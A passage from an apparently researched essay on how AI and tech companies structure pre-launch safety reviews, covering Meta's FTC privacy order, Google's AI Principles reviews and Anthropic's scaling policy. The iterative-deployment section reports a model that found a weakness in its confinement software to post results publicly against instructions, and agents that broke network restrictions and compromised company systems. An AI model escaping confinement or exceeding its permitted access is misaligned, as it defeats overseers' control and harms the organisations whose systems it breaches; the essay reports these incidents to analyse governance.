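The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal-audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett nevertheless found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics point out that risk staff can grow too close to the people earning the profits and may see only what those people choose to show them. With several groups in charge, each may also leave a problem to the others. Schuett answers that results depend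 on how a company sets the model up. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test.

His case for the third line is stronger, because part-time directors depend on executives for information and need an independent source inside the company. He develops it in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), while warning that audit adds friction and that senior managers can capture the auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical questions such as how much technical information auditors need and how often they should report. An auditor may discover that product teams routinely ignore the safety team, but the discovery can come months after an important launch has gone ahead.

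### Shared sign-off

Under shared sign-off, a launch needs the approval of both the product owner and the head of safety. Unlike a veto, this rule requires the product owner to sign for the risk too, so it keeps some of the product owner's responsibility that supporters of an advisory role want. Software teams follow the same principle, called segregation of duties, when they require someone other than the author of a change to approve it, so that no one person controls the whole process. Aviation and nuclear power have their own forms of independent sign-off.

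Two signatures can also weaken responsibility, if each person signs because the other has. When the two disagree, the executive above them both decides. The version of Anthropic's safety framework rated in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* placed the decision higher up, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework. This arrangement protects the public only if the officer can refuse the chief executive without losing the job.

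### Releasing gradually

All these arrangements assume that reviewers can find the danger before launch. OpenAI has long argued that some dangers appear only in use. Under its approach, which it calls "iterative deployment", it releases a system, sees what people do with it, and uses the lessons to make the next one safer. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, AI will advance through a series of steadily more useful systems, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". On this view, two more weeks of testing may achieve little if the testers don't know what to look for.

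*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes how OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. On one task, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to confine it, then posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, it found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. It then restored limited access.

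OpenAI learned this with little harm, but even this restricted trial had effects it could not undo. The company quickly closed the public post, but several outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own work. A limited trial is also a poor substitute for delay if nobody recognises the warning in time, as a more serious case described by Rosenbacke and colleagues shows. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests broke through network restrictions and compromised parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

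Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's general argument subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Zuckerberg applied the same burden of proof to surgery filters. Starting with few users doesn't always keep the harm small, either. Giving a badge to a tenth of Twitter's users would probably have limited the number of impostors, but a single user could turn a model's advice into a biological weapon.

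Gradual release works best alongside advice, shared sign-off or a veto, since someone must still decide when to widen access and when to stop. Advice may be enough when a company can detect a problem and reverse the change within hours. The case for a veto is strongest when the harm would fall on outsiders and the company can't undo the launch, as when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Because reviewers can be too cautious, there should usually be a way to override the veto. That power should belong to a board or another body that did not set the launch date, and that body should give written reasons when it overrides a veto.

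## Choosing which launches are reviewed: Meta's privacy reviews

A team with veto power can block only the launches it sees. Large platforms change their products thousands of times a year, so a company that wants safety reviews must decide which changes to review, how thoroughly, and who makes those decisions. Meta is the best-documented case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, ordered the company to review every new or changed product that uses people's data before launching it. The order is still in force, but in 2025 Meta began automating most of the reviews.

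### The 2012 settlement and the $5 billion penalty

In 2012 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. Facebook denied wrongdoing but settled. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), Facebook promised not to mislead users about privacy and to run a "comprehensive privacy program" for its current and future products. Facebook could largely decide for itself how to check each product.

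That was not enough, if the FTC's later allegations are right. In May 2012 Facebook added a notice to its main privacy page warning users that their friends' apps could collect information about them. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook removed the notice four months after the settlement became final, while the apps kept collecting the information. It also alleged that Facebook often enforced its rules more leniently against developers who made it money.

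The FTC began investigating Facebook in 2018, after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data. In July 2019 it announced a new settlement with a $5 billion penalty. This was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere, but only a little over a month of Facebook's revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it did too little to fix the causes of the violations.

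### Duties under the 2020 order

A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) set out the new duties, which last for at least 20 years. Protti (2020), then Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* that the company had agreed to "fundamentally shift" its approach. The order requires the company to have someone in his post.

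Suppose Instagram wants to show teenagers which of their friends are nearby. Before launch, Meta must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against them, and whether users get proper notice and a chance to consent. It must record the safeguards and the result, which might be approval, conditional approval or rejection. The same duties apply to every new or modified product, service or practice that uses people's information, however small the change.

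A change that poses a "material" risk to privacy also needs a longer written statement. The order's examples include completely new products, products for minors, and products that use health, financial or biometric data, so the friend-finder would need one. The statement must describe the data, the risks and the safeguards. It must also list any other protection the company knew about but decided not to use, and explain why. For example, if a reviewer had suggested showing only a teenager's city and the product team had insisted on showing the street, the statement would have to include the team's reason.

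One or more compliance officers run the whole programme, and one of them must be the chief privacy officer for product. Every three months they send the chief executive and an outside assessor the statements on riskier changes, a summary of those statements, and a list of every review decision. The FTC can ask for a copy.

To protect these officers from executives, the order requires a board privacy committee made up of independent directors to approve their appointment, and only a majority of that committee can remove them. The committee meets at least four times a year and sees the assessor without management present. Removing a committee member for good-faith work on the committee takes two-thirds of shareholders' votes, so an investor with a bare majority cannot do it alone.

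The company chooses an outside firm as the assessor, subject to approval by the committee and the FTC. The assessor tests the privacy programme every two years, after an initial six-month check, and may not rely mainly on what managers tell it. The chief executive and the compliance officers must certify to the FTC each quarter that the programme complies with the order in all material respects. Anyone who signs a false certificate risks personal civil and criminal penalties.

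This certificate gives Mark Zuckerberg a personal reason to care about the reviews, but he can sign it in good faith without having heard of a risky change. The order entitles him to rely on his own knowledge, certificates from his staff, and summary reports. The product summaries cover only changes that somebody has judged a material risk. If somebody wrongly classifies a change as minor, it will reach the assessor as one entry in a long list. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) reports an average of 1,200 reviews a month, or about 3,600 for each quarterly report.

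### Power to stop a launch under the order

The order requires Meta to review a product before launch, but it might not prevent a launch after a bad review. Reviewers can record that they "rejected" a product, but no clause bars the company from launching it anyway, and the compliance officers, the committee and the assessor have no veto. The order also requires safeguards against material risks that the company has identified, so Meta could breach it by launching the friend-finder with a serious known risk and no protection. The FTC would be responsible for pursuing that breach, probably after the launch.

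Of the five levels of authority, the order creates the second, a required review, with an unusually good record. The order sets no rule for settling disputes between reviewers and a product team, so they go to the company's ordinary hierarchy and ultimately to Zuckerberg. When the FTC announced the settlement, it said that the privacy committee would end his "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. He lost the power to dismiss the compliance officers but kept the power to decide on launches, because the committee receives briefings about privacy risks and has no vote on individual products.

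In practice, Meta went further than the order for several years. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that risk assessors had to approve updates before they went out to users, which is sign-off, the third level. The assessors also asked whether a change might harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. The FTC order covers only people's information, so a review limited to its terms would have missed the main harms in Facebook's disputes over feed ranking and surgery filters.

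These extra protections were valuable, but they were company policy, and the FTC order allowed Meta to weaken them at any time.

### The FTC's proposal to pause new products

Protiviti, the assessor Meta chose, reported in July 2021 on the programme's first six months. It found the main elements in place but unevenly developed, and concluded that the programme needed substantial further work. In May 2023 the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* used these findings to argue for much stricter terms. The order also accused Meta of misleading parents about Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, where coding errors had let some children talk to people their parents hadn't approved.

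The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps. It also wanted to stop Meta from making money from minors' data. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors Data* (2023), a law firm's commentary, objected that the pause would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

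The objection has some force, because the pause would have depended on the state of the whole programme, not on the merits of each product. A serious gap in staff training could have delayed a harmless feature, and the FTC's summary of the proposal mentions no exception for changes that would make a product safer. Once the assessor was satisfied, the pause would not have stopped a dangerous product. Still, it would have given Meta a strong reason to fix its reviews quickly, which a report every two years does not.

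Other parts of the FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* dealt more directly with the quality of reviews. Meta would have had to keep a list of its product changes, recording whether each had a privacy review and, if not, why not. Reviewers would have had to consider each feature both alone and as part of the larger product, since several harmless changes can be harmful together. For riskier launches, Meta would have had to check within 60 days whether the safeguards worked. The proposal also widened the definition of harm to include emotional distress and damage to mental health caused by the use of people's data.

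None of this has taken effect. Meta argued in court that the FTC could not rewrite a court-approved settlement, but Judge Timothy Kelly ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction. Meta then brought a second case on constitutional grounds, and failed in March 2024 to halt the FTC's proceedings. It also disputed the FTC's findings as inaccurate or incomplete.

In January 2025 the FTC decided that it had the authority to modify the order. Ferguson (2025), who later became the agency's chairman, agreed with the result in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. But in May an appeals court reversed Kelly's ruling. Judge Randolph (2025) wrote for the court in *United States v. Facebook, Inc.* that the privacy terms were part of the settlement Kelly had approved, so Kelly had to consider Meta's claims. The court did not decide whether the FTC could impose the pause.

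Meta renewed its request for an injunction, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request in April 2026, arguing that Meta had settled knowing that the law let the FTC modify its own orders. The two sides were still arguing over jurisdiction in November 2026, when Meta's lawyer told the judge that only his court could oversee the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Meta has therefore continued to launch products under the 2020 rules for more than three years.

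### Automated decisions

During that case, Meta changed how it carried out the reviews. The internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained showed the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Staff told them the new system was being introduced in April and May 2025.

Under this system, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for addressing them. The team itself verifies that it has met the requirements, and can then launch. People still review some projects, for instance when a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. But manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

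The automated process could miss the danger in the earlier live-chat example, in which adults could reach children by giving a false age. The product team could truthfully answer on the questionnaire that the feature checks users' ages. The system might then require the team to keep the check switched on, and once the team confirmed that it had, the feature would launch on Monday. The safety team discovered the danger only by trying to get round the check, which the automated process doesn't require anyone to do.

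Meta said that the change would simplify decisions, and that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" while people still handled "novel and complex issues". Protti, by now responsible for a much larger review system, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams". The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and integrity, which includes violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts can be true if Meta automates reviews of only minor changes in those areas. Whether people review the serious changes would then depend on how the system distinguishes them from minor ones.

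Former staff doubted that product teams would do this well. Zvika Krieger, who directed Meta's responsible innovation team until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them mainly on other things, including how quickly they launch products. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive, speaking anonymously, expected more launches with less scrutiny and therefore more harm. Another former employee thought the change might not serve Meta's interests, since outsiders examine each of its launches and regularly find problems it should have taken more seriously.

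Meta replied that it audits automated decisions on projects no person has assessed. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, said a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI because people can only do so much, but that people should still check the system. Krieger also accepted that Meta could streamline its reviews, provided it didn't automate too much.

There is a good case for some automation. An average of 1,200 reviews a month is more than 50 every working day, and people who see that many forms, most of them harmless, may start approving them without much thought. Human reviewers also make bad decisions about important products. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) reports that staff from Meta's legal, policy and engineering departments, including its chief ethicist, approved rules that let its chatbots have "sensual"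 conversations with children.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, nevertheless oppose using AI for these assessments. They argue that an AI system copies patterns from past reviews, so it will miss new risks and repeat Meta's old mistakes. The claim about new risks is too sweeping, since a capable language model can suggest misuses that no earlier review mentioned. The claim about old mistakes is more persuasive, because a system trained on Meta's past approvals would learn how much risk Meta used to accept and apply that standard without anyone having to defend it again.

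Users in the European Union may notice less difference. An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions and oversight for EU products and user data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to do more to protect users from harmful content. Meta could evidently keep a separate process where it thought the law or its regulators called for one.

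### What a small error rate can hide

Suppose a company makes 10,000 product changes a year and automates the decision on 9,000 of them. If the software wrongly passes 1% of those as low-risk, 90 risky changes a year will launch without human review. The 1% is hypothetical, and Allyn and Bond give no error rate for Meta's system.

An accuracy of 99% mostly reflects how many changes are harmless. If 300 of the 10,000 changes are really risky, the software has missed 90 of them, or 30%. A company that wants to know whether its sorting works should therefore measure the share of risky changes the software misses rather than its overall accuracy.

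Audits can help estimate that number, but auditors who check a small random sample will find few of the mistakes. If they pick 180 of the 9,000 automated decisions at random, they should expect to find about two of the 90 errors, with roughly a one-in-six chance of finding none. They would do better to concentrate on features that children use or that let strangers contact people.

Automation could still improve safety overall if the company used the time it saved for the remaining manual reviews. Suppose its reviewers have 20,000 hours a year to review 10,000 changes, or two hours for each. If software handles 9,000 changes and the company keeps all its reviewers, they can spend 20 hours on each of the remaining 1,000, and would probably catch problems that they used to miss. But if the company also cuts the reviewers' time by 90%, each manual review gets two hours again. The company then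 saves money, but the 90 risky changes still launch without manual review.

In October 2025, Meta laid off some of the employees who monitored risks to users' privacy, the New York Times reported. The amount of time the remaining reviewers have for each case is not public, so it is unclear which of the two outcomes is closer to Meta's. But layoffs so soon after the automation suggest that Meta used at least part of the saving to cut costs.

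None of this necessarily breaks the 2020 order. The order requires a review of every change but doesn't say that a person must do it, so an automated decision could comply as long as the system really assesses the risks and the company keeps the records. Meta could keep reporting thousands of reviews a quarter, and its chief executive could keep certifying compliance, while fewer and fewer people checked for problems before a launch. A review rule should therefore specify which changes a person must examine and let the safety team require manual review of any other change. If only the product team can request manual review, the changes that most need it may not get it.

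Courts have continued to punish Meta over privacy, mainly for what it told the public. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about subjects including data privacy and its investigation of outside app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports. A penalty that large gives Meta a strong reason to describe its privacy practices accurately, but less reason to review products well, because even a superficial review can be described accurately.

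The assessor can better judge the reviews because it receives every decision and can test a sample. But the public can learn little from its work. When the FTC published its case for the pause in 2023, it blacked out the assessor's findings on Meta's product reviews.

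## Placing the reviewers in the company: Google's AI Principles reviews

A company that wants its launches reviewed can put the reviewers in one central team, spread them among the groups that build products, or send cases to a council of senior executives. Google has used all three since 2018, when it began checking projects against its AI Principles, its published ethical commitments on AI. Unlike Meta's privacy reviews, Google's were not ordered by a regulator, so the company could decide who had to ask for one and what a refusal would mean.

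### The process from 2018

Google set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 after controversy over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. That December, Google described how its AI Principles reviews worked. The team, which included social scientists, ethicists, human-rights specialists and lawyers, made the first assessment. A group of senior experts from across the company supplied technical knowledge, and a council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases.

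Suppose a product team built software that recognises faces in photographs and asked for a review. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, the reviewers would first identify the relevant principles. They would then weigh the likely benefits and harms, consult specialists in areas such as privacy and security, and look to earlier decisions as precedents. After deciding whether Google should pursue the software, they would recommend tests and changes. Their decision could also become a precedent, so a team that later wanted to recognise faces in video might have to explain why its product was different.

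Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, which covers 2022, lists the possible results of a review as approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. When a new application might affect several product areas, the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior leaders from Google's research, product and business teams, made the final decision.

Google had completed more than 100 reviews by December 2018, and most of the projects passed. It held back a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built into their software until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. It also changed some research on lip-reading software to explain how the software could help people with disabilities and what limits made misuse less likely. By 2022 the reviewers had handled thousands of cases. They often required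 teams to test their products with people from varied backgrounds.

On paper, Google's reviewers could refuse a product, a power no rule gave safety staff in the Facebook, YouTube and Twitter cases. But they could generally refuse only what a team brought to them. Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat* reports that two employees told Bloomberg the reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside sensitive areas such as biometrics. A product manager who expected a refusal therefore had a good reason not to request a review. This may partly explain why Google's clearest example of a refusal is facial recognition, a form of biometrics.

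### Central reviewers, product reviewers and executives

In the earlier live-chat example, a reviewer on the video team would probably know how the age check worked and could object while engineers were still designing it, without waiting for another department. But the reviewer would report to the person trying to launch on Monday.

A central team has a different boss and sees products from the whole company, so it might remember that another app had the same problem. But it would take longer to understand this app, and the video team might have to wait for its review. If the two sides disagreed, executives could settle the matter in one meeting, and nobody in the company could ignore their decision. The executives would know the least about the age check, though, and some would have growth targets of their own.

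Google combined these arrangements. Its cloud and health businesses had their own review committees, and in 2022 it created a separate process for consumer hardware. The health committee set a policy for withdrawing Google's reports on people's movements during the Covid-19 pandemic if the data became less reliable. Setting that policy required people who understood the data. In the three-lines model, reviewers like these would usually belong to the first line and a central team to the second.

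The weak point was the escalation rule. An application that affects several product areas isn't necessarily more dangerous than one that affects a single area, but it probably matters more to the business. The central reviewers therefore made the final decision mainly on smaller launches, while a group of leaders that included the heads of product and business groups decided the big ones. A company that escalates cases because they affect several product areas should include people on the council who have no stake in the launch.

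Google also sought advice from outside the company. In 2019 it announced a council of eight members, including an economist, a philosopher and a former diplomat, who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. The council would have offered opinions, with no power over launches. Google dissolved it within days, on 4 April, explaining in an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

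### The launch of Bard

Google faced a much harder test after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Employees told Bloomberg that Google had until then been cautious about putting generative AI into its main products (*Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say*, reprinted in The Star, 2023). In March 2023, Google introduced a rival chatbot, Bard.

Shortly before the launch, Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. Eighteen current and former workers made the broader complaint that Google was neglecting its ethical commitments in order to keep up with competitors, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), another reprint.

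Jen Gennai, who founded and led the Responsible Innovation team, reportedly overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard not ready for launch. She said the decision was not hers alone, according to 9to5Google. An anonymous former senior employee alleged in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* that reviewers had called Bard unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses. Gennai defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that demonstrations did not typically go through those review steps, but the former employee flatly rejected this.

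Bloomberg's sources also said that ethics staff felt "disempowered and demoralized" and that Google had told them not to get in the way of its generative AI tools. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

These accounts come largely from unhappy staff, some of them anonymous, and Bard's bad diving advice does not show that anyone followed it. Gennai's defence also has some merit, since Bard carried a warning that it might be inaccurate and releasing a preview can be a sensible way to find faults. But if a preview needs less review than a product, the people planning a launch can reduce scrutiny by calling it a preview. Even on Gennai's account, the reviewers who objected did not have the final say.

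Central reviewers are supposed to be safer from this kind of pressure because they don't work for the product team. At Google, the pressure seems to have come through their own director. A company could guard against that fairly easily by sending the reviewers' original assessment to whoever makes the final decision and marking any changes their manager wants.

### Breaking up the Responsible Innovation team

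Gennai left her post in January 2024, and Google split up the team. According to BTW Media, about 90% of its staff moved to trust and safety and the rest stayed, and a second influential member, Sara Tangdall, left the same month. The team had carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard. Meta's privacy reviewers did about that many every two weeks, though for much smaller changes.

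According to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a summary of Wired's report, a Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Google also said the move would put the team at the centre of its trust-and-safety work. Some employees doubted that the company could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, because it had not explained who would check projects against the principles, or how.

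Later changes support Google's claim in one respect. In April 2024 its chief executive, Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the company was standardising launch requirements for AI features and that trust and safety was investing more in testing. By February 2026, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), products built on its models went systematically through launch software and central expert reviews. If that is accurate, Google now reviews launches that the old team would have missed because nobody asked it to look. But the reviewers lost a small team of their own, whose main job was the AI Principles and whose director could speak for it.

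The reviewers also lost some of their grounds for refusing projects in February 2025, when Google rewrote the principles and dropped its list of applications it would not pursue. The list had included weapons and some forms of surveillance. A reviewer who could once reject a weapons project by citing the ban now has to argue that the risks are too great for the benefits, and the product group can usually cite many benefits.

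The 2018 process had covered business deals as well as products. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes one such deal, an AI agreement with the Pentagon that he opposed while he was a researcher at DeepMind. He lobbied Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, over lunch and wrote directly to a chief executive, but Google signed the deal. Turner wasn't a reviewer, so his failure to stop the deal is weak evidence about the reviews. But he had to rely on personal access, much like the ethics workers whom Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed.

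### Approval of the Gemini models

Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, builds its Gemini models and has had its own safety framework since May 2024. The second version, from February 2025, named some of the bodies that could approve its plans for handling a dangerous model. They included DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most mental work.)

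The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), is vaguer about who approves a release. If a model has reached a capability threshold, DeepMind will release it "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable", meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The three-sentence section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate disputes, but no body or officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, judges it an improvement overall but calls this section "thin" and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

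The rule is nevertheless firmer than the one the AI Principles reviewers worked under. It requires a form of sign-off whether or not a team asks for a review, and it also covers some high-risk uses of a model inside Google. But DeepMind may give a model to a small number of trusted testers without the full assessment if the same unnamed "governance function" accepts the risk.

Whoever approves a release also has a lot of discretion. DeepMind can take into account that a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release would add little to the danger. That reasoning may well be right for a single release, but if every lab follows it, the least careful lab sets the standard for the rest. Under the framework, safeguards should also be proportionate to a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation", so an approver who wants to release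 a model early can find support in the text.

The February progress report is more specific about who approves releases. Google's models go to "Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases". That passage does not name the forum's members or explain how they vote and who can overrule them, so an outsider cannot tell whether safety staff could stop a release or would be outvoted. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, only makes recommendations.

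Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free of charge on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. Its head of product for Gemini explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through testing before release, so the missing report doesn't show that anybody skipped a review. But the public couldn't check that testing without a report, even though Google had promised governments it would disclose its models' risks.

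Google published more about Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outside organisations. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon", and it became generally available on 13 October, according to a later post by Kavukcuoglu. If the forum had not approved the model by 30 September, its members would have known that a refusal would force Google to go back on a public announcement. A lab that wants its approvers to feel free to refuse should get their decision before it announces anything.

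### Moving the responsibility team out of DeepMind

In August 2026, Google prepared to move DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people into its global affairs division, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports. Demis Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive that month, while Google struggled to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

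The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, reports that team members feared for the independence of their research and expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to test. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their contribution to safety.

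Google had given almost the opposite reason in April 2024, when Pichai moved responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". That move put the researchers' knowledge of the models ahead of their independence. In principle the later move could do the reverse, since DeepMind's leaders would no longer manage staff who criticise its models. But global affairs also handles lobbying and public policy, so it has its own reasons to dislike an alarming test result. At Facebook, the head of public policy objected to "Sparing Sharing". Google may also lose a second opinion. In February 2026, trust and safety and DeepMind's responsibility staff still had separate heads, who jointly introduced the company's annual report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

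Where reviewers work and whom they report to are separate decisions, so the trade-off between knowledge and independence is less sharp than Google's reorganisations suggest. Testers can sit beside the developers, with a written right to use the model and see its test results, while someone outside both the product and policy departments decides their pay and promotion. This would slow things down somewhat whenever the testers' two managers disagreed, and it would work only if the testers could take their findings straight to the body that approves the release.

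## Setting release conditions and naming an approver: Anthropic

Anthropic names two approvers for releases: its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind's framework leaves release decisions to an unnamed "governance function". Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before any other lab had such a framework, and has rewritten it several times since.

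A written condition helps a safety reviewer because the company accepts it before anyone knows which product it will delay. At Facebook, Margaret Gould Stewart had to convince Mark Zuckerberg that surgery filters did harm. If a rule had required evidence that such filters were safe, she could have pointed out that nobody had produced any. Naming an officer who must approve launches also makes it visible when one goes ahead without approval. How much protection this provides depends on who interprets the condition and who can change it, and at Anthropic the two approvers have a large role in both.

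### Thresholds and required safeguards, 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. It rewrote the procedure in October 2024, and version 2.2 (2025) shows how the revised procedure worked.

If Anthropic trained a model much more capable than the last one it had fully tested, its staff would test the new model and argue in a report that it was still well below each capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chief executive and the RSO would then decide whether the report was convincing. If it was not, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold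 and apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). A second report had to show that those safeguards were good enough, and the same two people judged it. If they rejected it, Anthropic had to restrict the release. The two approvers had to inform the board before going ahead but did not need its consent.

This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release the model, the opposite of what Zuckerberg did with Instagram's surgery filters. Under the policy, if Anthropic had a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards, it could also use temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking some answers. Failing that, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if it could not secure them against theft.

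In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of the policy in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much riskier, which is plausible. But it responded partly by loosening the rules. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped a requirement for a specific safety margin that the tests had not been able to measure.

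### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The condition affected the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer show that the model was safely below the weapons threshold, although it had not established that the model was above it. It therefore released Opus 4 on 22 May with the ASL-3 safeguards in force. These included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block those that could help someone make a weapon. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that it was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

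If the safety staff had needed to prove the model was dangerous, the same results would have allowed its release without the extra safeguards. The case is therefore good evidence that a written condition can get safeguards built. It is weaker evidence about the RSO's authority, because there is no sign that the chief executive wanted to release the model without those safeguards.

Anthropic had also made the condition easier to meet eight days before the release. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May, stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against employees with privileged access to the model's weights, or against employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that theft by one of a few insiders would add little to it. That may well be right, but a company that changes a requirement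 days before having to meet it will find it hard to convince outsiders that the requirement affected its decision to release.

### Risk reports in place of fixed requirements

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

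The difference is clearest for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. The 2025 text required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing such a model. Version 3.0 recommends roughly that level to the industry. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and report on all of this.

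The new system centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on its public models and some of those it uses internally. Each report describes the dangers, test results and safeguards, and explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" on any release plans that follow from it. They then send their decision to the board.

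Anthropic can release a model without writing a new Risk Report, but it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The larger change under version 3.0 is that an RSO who opposes a release may have to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, as Google's reviewers now do. In 2025, the RSO could point to a required safeguard that was missing.

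Outside review makes up for some of this. Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish its disagreements. But the reviewer has 30 days to comment, and Anthropic can wait up to a week after sending the report to the board before sending it to the reviewer. The criticism may therefore arrive after the two executives have decided, and it doesn't bind them.

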